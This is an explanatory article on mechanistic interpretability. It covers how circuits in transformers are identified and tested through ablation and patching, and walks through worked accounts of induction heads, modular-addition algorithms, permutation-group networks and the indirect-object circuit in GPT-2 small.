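# Circuits recovered for algorithmic tasks in language models, and attribution graphs over sparse features

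## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic steps whose constants (the weights) are learned in training and carry no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these weights and the intermediate values the network computes (its activations) to work out what procedure the network carries out. The field usually explains behaviours in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that accounts for one behaviour, described as components and the causal connections between them. Researchers have proposed circuits for repeating a pattern from earlier in a text, adding numbers, comparing years and naming the recipient in a sentence. How much of the computation a circuit explains depends on what counts as a component and which tests the circuit has passed.

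### The transformer as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

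Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token position to another. After them comes an MLP, a layer of neurons that works on each position separately. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output of one attention head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right),$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The formula falls into two halves. The QK part, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, determines where the head looks. The OV part, $W_O W_V$, determines what it copies from there. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and the token with the highest logit is the likeliest continuation.

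Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can separate the contributions to it. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, the logits split exactly into a term for the direct path from the current token to the output and one term for each head. Elhage and colleagues could turn the weights of such a model into readable tables. The split is less clean in models with more layers, which have more paths, and in models with MLPs, which are not linear. These models can still be described as graphs in which the components are nodes and an edge runs from each component to every later one that takes its input from the stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

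That leaves open what a node is. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads. The model they studied, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are only 144 to test. But a whole head may have several functions, and treating an entire MLP as one node leaves the work of thousands of neurons unexplained. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses finer nodes, either single neurons or learned features, which are easier to describe but vastly more numerous. It counts the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, and it lets both nodes and edges differ from one input to the next.

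For years most of the field thought neurons made poor nodes, even though they look like the natural fine-grained choice. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature is a direction or learned unit that responds to one describable property of the input or output. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles but many more at nearly right angles, and features stored along these directions rarely interfere if few are active at a time. If this is right, it makes sense to recover the features first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns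 to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of a large set, and those features can then serve as nodes. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the features always miss some of the computation.

Researchers now disagree about whether large models use superposition. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that it has mostly been studied in idealised settings, with sparse and uncorrelated features. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because features could be at right angles to one another without lining up with the neurons, one of three alternatives in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay offered as a working hypothesis, and argues that the field misread its classic examples. Preliminary audits of one model,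 Qwen3-32B, found that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position and expects superposition only in the residual stream.

### Ablation and patching

Suppose a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". One way to find the components responsible is to disable them and see how the answer changes. Zero ablation does this by replacing a component's output with zeros. If the logit for "Rome" drops sharply, the component mattered somehow. But zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on an earlier one's average output as a sort of constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to the Colosseum.

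Mean ablation instead replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the prompts and keeps information they share, so the prompts must differ in whatever the ablation is meant to remove. For example, averaging over prompts about landmarks in Rome would leave "Rome" in place. Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' task repeats a name, so they averaged over sentences with three different names to avoid preserving the repetition.

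Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend something more targeted. Activation patching replaces a component's output with the value that it takes on another input:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one component, say one MLP, with the saved value.
3. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those of an undisturbed run.
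4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Activations carry many facts at once, such as that the text is English, that it makes a statement about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation can ruin the answer by destroying any of them. Patching between the Louvre and Colosseum sentences is more informative because the sentences differ only in the landmark, so the patch changes nothing else. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead pick out the components that carry the language. The experiment misses any component that does the same thing in both sentences, such as marking that the next word should be a place, because patching it makes no difference.

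Patching also runs in two directions. Call the Colosseum sentence clean and the Louvre sentence corrupted. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary to keep the answer. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. For denoising, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, favour a normalised score based on the logit difference $LD$, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris":

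$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $LD$ were 4 on the clean sentence, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching the component, the patch would have restored 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75%.

Such numbers depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two common methods, swapping the subject for a similar one and adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping, which hardly stood out. They tentatively suggest that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces, which is a good reason to prefer swapping.

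Patching a component disturbs everything downstream of it. Path patching confines the change to chosen routes from one component to another. Without it, an experimenter cannot tell whether component A affects the output through component B or acts on the output directly while B merely boosts or dampens the signal. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the idea to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream. Its output on input $x$ is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input occurs four times, once for each path through the network, so one can give each occurrence its own label:

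$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

We can test the claim that $f_1$ does not use what $f_0$ writes by setting $x_3$ to the Louvre sentence and the other three to the Colosseum sentence. If the claim is true, the output stays the same.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A set of components with large patching effects is only a candidate. To test the set as a whole, Wang and colleagues keep it and ablate everything else. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F(C)$ the average score on the task, usually a logit difference, when only $C$ is left intact. The backslash means removal, so $M \setminus K$ is the full model with the components in $K$ ablated. The three criteria are:

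- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: for every subset $K \subseteq C$, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- Minimality: for every node $v \in C$ there is some $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Many papers rescale faithfulness so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than ablating every node: $(F(C) - F(\varnothing)) / (F(M) - F(\varnothing))$. A score above 1 is also a mismatch. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same three criteria and reports that a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin, while a set of 189 heads did better on its own than the intact model. Averaging can also hide a circuit's errors. A circuit that overshoots on half of the prompts and undershoots on the other half may match the model's mean score exactly. Goldowsky-Dill and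 colleagues warn of this cancellation, and their main measure takes the difference on each prompt before averaging.

A more serious problem with faithfulness is that a circuit can score perfectly while missing part of the mechanism, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a toy case. Suppose a model contains two identical, separate sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by an OR operation, so that the model answers correctly if either one works. A correct answer scores 1 and a failure scores 0. A researcher who has found only $C_1$ measures $F(C_1) = 1$ and $F(M) = 1$, although half of the mechanism is missing. The completeness test detects the omission when $K = C_1$, because removing $K$ from the proposed circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, while removing it from the model leaves $C_2$, which scores 1.

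This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. When researchers ablate an important head, other heads sometimes partly compensate for the loss, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of these backups as OR gates. Noising one branch of an OR gate changes nothing because the other branch still supplies the answer, so a search that noises components one at a time misses both, while one that denoises them finds both. With an AND gate, where both inputs must be right, noising finds both and denoising finds neither.

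Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, observe that most automatic search methods rely on noising. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, they compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits of the same size found by combining noising and denoising. Although the two kinds were about equally faithful, removing the combined circuits reduced the model's performance more, and repeated searches for them from different random starts agreed more closely.

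Testing completeness in full is rarely possible, because the number of subsets doubles with every added component. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) counts 8,192 subsets for a circuit of 13 edges, and a circuit of 400 edges has $2^{400}$. Wang and colleagues therefore had to sample subsets. Chen and colleagues, like Arora and colleagues, use "completeness" for a different test that needs less computation: they ablate the circuit itself and check that the model can no longer do the task. This checks only the subset $K = C$. It detects the missing $C_2$, but it cannot replace a faithfulness test. Removing one input of an AND gate breaks the behaviour, so a circuit can pass with the other input missing. A paper that reports a "complete" circuit may mean either test, so one has to check which it used.

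*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four versions of minimality, all relative to a chosen standard of faithfulness. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one component whose removal breaks faithfulness. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single component breaks it, and in a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of components does. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit. The OR example fits these definitions badly. The true mechanism, $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, fails even the weakest of them because no single removal breaks it, while the incomplete $C_1$ fits them well. Searching for the smallest faithful circuit therefore tends to discard redundant parts, even when the model uses them. The formula of Wang and colleagues avoids rejecting the true mechanism by allowing other nodes to be removed first. Once $C_2$ is removed, removing any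 node of $C_1$ has a visible effect.

### What it can mean to have the circuit

A researcher who claims to have found the circuit for a behaviour may mean one of several things. The most demanding claim is a weight-level account, which explains what every weight in the network contributes. Elhage and colleagues came close to this for their one-layer models. In 2023, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues contrasted toy networks, in which researchers understood every neuron, with state-of-the-art networks, for which this was not yet possible. A weight-level account makes predictions for any input, including inputs nobody has tried, so a single wrong prediction counts against it.

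A tested subgraph is a more modest result. It is a set of components that passes ablation tests over a whole task, such as thousands of sentences built from a few templates. The result has been shown only for those sentences, that ablation method and that score. It may also identify only which heads carry a behaviour, since ablation scores alone don't show what each head computes.

A single-prompt graph traces how the model reached one output from one input, usually with part of the effect left unexplained. It can include hundreds of features and a strength for every edge, and this detail makes it easy to mistake for a more general account. The graph does not establish that the model uses the same features when the wording changes. Showing that requires tracing more prompts and comparing them, or running ablations over the whole task.

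## Algorithms recovered in full from small transformers

The accounts that come closest to explaining a model at the level of its weights are of very small networks. The two best known explain how a two-layer model repeats a pattern and how a one-layer network adds numbers modulo 113. Both have broadly held up, though later work has revised some details and disputed others.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" once and later reaches "Ada" again. "Quill" is then a good guess for the next token, even if the name never occurred in the training data. Elhage and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs makes this guess. Treating each name as one token, it takes two heads:

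1. In layer 1, a previous-token head at "Quill" attends one position back and writes a vector into the residual stream that amounts to the label "preceded by Ada". It labels every other position in the same way.
2. In layer 2, another head operates at the later "Ada". Its QK part compares the current token with the labels, and the best match is at "Quill".
3. The OV part of the second head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit for "Quill".

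Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. A single layer cannot do this, because an attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions it connects, and before layer 1 has run the stream at "Quill" holds nothing about the token before it. Write $e$ for a token's vector and $W'_O W'_V$ for the OV part of the previous-token head. After layer 1 the stream at "Quill" contains $e_{\text{Quill}} + W'_O W'_V\, e_{\text{Ada}}$, so the score that the later "Ada" gives to "Quill" contains the term

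$$e_{\text{Ada}}^{T}\; W_Q^{T} W_K\; W'_O W'_V\; e_{\text{Ada}}.$$

If the account is right, the product of these matrices should have high values where the left and right tokens are the same. One can check this from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues summarized the matrices by their eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when a matrix maps vectors roughly onto themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. This is good evidence but not proof, because some matrices with positive eigenvalues do not copy. Elhage and colleagues also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the heads still attended to the correct positions.

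Partly because of a bug in the analysis code, the first version of the account described the induction heads as relying on a single layer-1 head. The corrected calculation showed that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

In larger models, MLPs and extra layers make the weights much harder to multiply out. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise the logit of that following token. These heads formed abruptly in models with more than one layer, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the models became much better at using context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text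 grew from under 0.15 nats (the natural-log unit of prediction error) to about 0.4.

Timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each attention head blend a token's key (the vector that other positions match against) with the key of the token before it. This gives a single layer the information that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models normally gain little from a long context, but with this change they acquired in-context learning. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

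For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test but also made more abstract matches, such as attending to the corresponding word in another language, which the two-step mechanism does not explain. So a paper that reports induction heads in a large model, such as those in the GPT-2 small circuit that names a sentence's recipient, may have established what the heads do without tracing the weights behind them.

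### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Its only tokens are the numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, so it is not a language model. The training data was 30% of the 12,769 possible inputs.

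The algorithm arranges the numbers around a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Angles return to zero after a full turn, just as sums do modulo 113, so adding the angles adds the numbers. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$. Call the two angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$. Attention and the MLP then combine the four values according to the identities

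$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

Since $\alpha+\beta$ equals $w_k(a+b)$, the output matrices can compare the result with every possible answer $c$, using

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This last step is only a weighted sum, because the values for $c$ are fixed numbers stored in the weights. The logit for $c$ is the sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over several frequencies, and each term reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

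For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 50 corresponds to an angle of 70.1° and 80 to 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 38.2°, the angle for 17.

Frequency 14 alone would be a poor guide, though. Each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps cover 112/113, and 25 lands almost on top of 17. It scores 0.998 against 1 for the right answer, a gap that small errors could easily close. At frequency 35, eight steps make two full turns and almost half of another, which puts 25 nearly opposite 17. Nanda and colleagues found that their network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which give these scores:

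| Frequency | $c = 17$ | $c = 25$ | $c = 33$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies have equal weight, the highest-scoring answers after 17 are 33 and 1, at 2.59 each. The network's weights are not quite equal, but the principle is the same.

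The network's weights and activations both provide evidence that it works this way. The embedding has sizeable components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of them. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along those ten directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explains 93% to 98% of the variance in the MLP's output. The full formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

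Nanda and colleagues then ran ablations in Fourier space, writing the logits for all input pairs as a sum of waves and deleting chosen waves. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies clearly damaged performance, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. The algorithm is therefore highly faithful, and the network cannot do the task without it. The parts outside it seem to be mostly noise.

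A single frequency explained most of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%. But the formulas describe the neurons' outputs without explaining how the network produces them. It was still unclear how ReLUs, which only replace negative values with zero, could perform the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require.

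The account also explained grokking, the delay of thousands of epochs between the network memorising its training examples and being able to do unseen sums. Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit's formation by measuring how well the network did with only the key frequencies and how badly it did without them. The circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the loss on unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. The frequencies a network ends up with seem to be a matter of chance. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to the random initial weights in a related two-layer network.

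### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and argued that similar networks often use another one. They trained transformers whose attention was constant, so that it could not help with multiplication. These networks appeared to average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza algorithm.

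In the example above, the average of the points for 50 and 80 lies at 19.1°, exactly half of 38.2°. The network then only has to double the angle. ReLUs can do that approximately, because they can compute absolute values and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is the distance of the average point from the centre of the circle. It is 0.63 for 50 and 80 at frequency 14, but close to zero for two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so the pizza algorithm can barely compute their sum at that frequency and has to rely on other frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. With three circles left, that network got 91.4%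 of sums right, while a network with ordinary attention got all of them right.

As attention was changed gradually from constant to ordinary, the networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had cleanly circular embeddings, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the non-circular solutions largely unexplained. Because networks can reach the same answers with different algorithms, a detailed account of one network may not apply to another.

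Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there were two algorithms. In each of hundreds of trained networks, they grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. With both constant and ordinary attention, the inputs nearly always formed the flat disc produced by adding two points on a circle. They also formed this disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, where two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

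This is strong evidence about what enters the neurons, but it does not show that everything afterwards is the same. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how much the correct logit varies when $a-b$ is held fixed, relative to its total variation. The score was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network, and a shared disc does not explain this difference.

Clock-like logits do not prove that a network multiplies as the clock does, either. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports scores of 0.976 to 0.990 on the same measure for networks that receive the two numbers through separate weights. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks of this type arrange their inputs on a torus, the surface of a ring, and also produce logits that barely depend on $a-b$. *Grokking Can Be Steered* also reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in a perfect pizza's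 logits, and vice versa. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues measured is too high for a pure pizza, but it does not show where in the network the multiplication happens.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both algorithms as versions of a more general one. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of near neighbours. At frequency 14, the nearest neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25, followed by 1 and 33, and the other frequencies rule them out.

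On this view, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their bound implies that six random frequencies have a 90% probability of giving the right answer a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five. The more general description fits a wide range of networks partly because it leaves out details, such as whether a network will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which was one of the main ways to tell the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm.

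### Permutations and the rival readings

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, which is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

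The main test case was a network that combines permutations of five objects. These permutations form a group with 120 elements, called $S_5$. Two representations of the group explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One consists of 4×4 matrices, and the other only records whether a permutation is even or odd. Keeping only the part of the logits explained by these two representations lowered the test loss by 70%.

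Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test simple facts about the combined permutation, such as whether it sends 1 to 5. The permutations that do so form a coset, a shifted copy of a subgroup. In their worked example, each of the two input permutations adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, and the two values sum to zero if and only if the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. The ReLU discards negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The 25 facts of this kind together identify any permutation.

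The two teams studied the same kind of network but disagree about whether its neurons multiply matrices or test for membership of a coset. Part of the reason is mathematical. The permutations that send 1 to 5, for example, form a coset. The function that is 1 on this coset and 0 elsewhere lies entirely within the space of the 4×4 representation once its average is subtracted. Weights that sort permutations into such cosets therefore look like weights that store the representation, and explained variance cannot distinguish the two.

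Recent work strengthens the evidence for what the two readings share. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the group alone, before any training, which subspace the embeddings should end up in. For $S_5$ this subspace has 16 of the 120 dimensions, and ordinary training ended with a median of 90.5% of the embedding inside it. When they confined the network to this subspace from the start, the median time to generalise fell from 64,050 steps to 150. They also proved that a network given only whether each permutation is even or odd can get at most one in 60 input pairs right. These results establish which information the network needs, but they are compatible with either reading of the neurons.

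Results on modular addition also do not always carry over to other tasks. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced the residual stream to have a fixed length, which favours storing information as angles. This removed the delay before generalisation on modular addition, but on $S_5$ the constrained networks memorised the training data and did not generalise within the training window.

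### Proofs built from the mechanism

Explained variance and ablation scores are averages with no agreed passing threshold. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter standard. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but a researcher who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a good lower bound on accuracy with less computation. Where the explanation is missing or wrong, the proof has to assume the worst case, and the bound becomes weak or useless.

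They tried this on small transformers that pick the largest number from a list. Shorter proofs did require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. These are harmless on a typical input, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach to address the gap in the modular addition account. It studied networks of the pizza type and explained the MLP as approximating an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total is close to the trigonometric function needed to compute the logits. This explains how ReLUs can produce the function without multiplying.

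Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the standard to $S_5$ in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their description draws on both representations and cosets, and Jeong and colleagues credit it with reconciling the two readings. They used it to guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They could not prove any meaningful bound from the earlier explanations alone, even though both had passed their own ablation or causal tests.

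## The circuit that names the recipient in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is an ordinary language model, far larger than any of these networks. The best-known account of a circuit in it is a tested subgraph. Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and built sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

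The model does the task well. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit for the recipient was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the subject (here "John"), and it was higher in 99.3% of them. The recipient's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

A model could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

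| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | labels "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | same |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers away from "John" |
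| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last "to" | varies | partly replaces the name movers if they are ablated |

### Tracing the answer backwards

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back towards the input. At each stage they used path patching on every head in turn, taking the replacement activations from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Because no name repeats in that sentence, nothing marks Anna or Paul as the recipient.

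Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads give "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. To check that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's OV part and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names in the same way, but their OV parts lower the name's logit.

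Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Attention depends on a query, the vector with which the current position searches earlier ones, so they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. The heads that mattered were 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so these four are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

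These heads send two signals. One amounts to "avoid the name John", and the other to "avoid the place where the repeated name first occurred". To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing both names with others in the same order keeps the position signal and scrambles the name signal. Swapping the first two names keeps the name signal and inverts the position signal. These are the resulting logit differences:

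| Name signal | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up. If $s$ is 1 for an intact signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for an inverted one, the logit difference is close to

$$2.31\, s_{\text{position}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}.$$

Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself. Position here probably means the distance between the two mentions of "John", because adding words to the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference.

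The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", yet their output contains the position of the first, so some earlier head must have put that information there. Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values (the vectors that a head copies from) identified four heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend directly to the first "John", while 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the word after it, as induction heads do. Patching the induction heads' keys then led to the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. On random repeated tokens, all of these heads showed the attention patterns their labels imply. The circuit uses the induction heads' output in an unusual way, to locate the first "John" rather than to predict the next word.

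A further experiment confirmed that the position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering only the position information in these heads' output caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering only the name caused less than 8%. The remaining heads in these two classes, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have blurrier attention patterns and act mainly on the S-inhibition heads' keys.

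### Backup heads and the completeness test

Ablating all three name movers, the heads that appear to write the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues repeated the first path patching experiment on the ablated model and found that other heads now had large direct effects on the logits. They labelled eight of these backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off they call arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, and the others are a mixed group, including one that favours the subject. The negative name movers also became weaker, and head 10.7 began to contribute positively to the logit difference.

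With the backups included, the circuit has 26 heads and passes the basic tests. When Wang and colleagues ablated all other heads, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit recovers 87% of the performance. The circuit also meets their minimality criterion, because removing any head after certain others are gone changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

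The completeness results were mixed. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model produced small gaps between the two. Wang and colleagues then searched greedily, adding one head at a time to the removed set to make its effect as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set they found consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, a combination with no obvious meaning.

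This failure means that the circuit does not reliably predict the model's behavior when several of the circuit's parts are removed. The score ignores sign, so it does not show whether the model or the circuit performed better, but the most likely explanation is that the model has other redundant routes outside the 26 heads. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads supports this explanation. Although its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, it clearly failed when whole classes of heads were removed. Adding the backup heads fixed that problem, but the greedy search found gaps about as large in both circuits, so other omissions remained.

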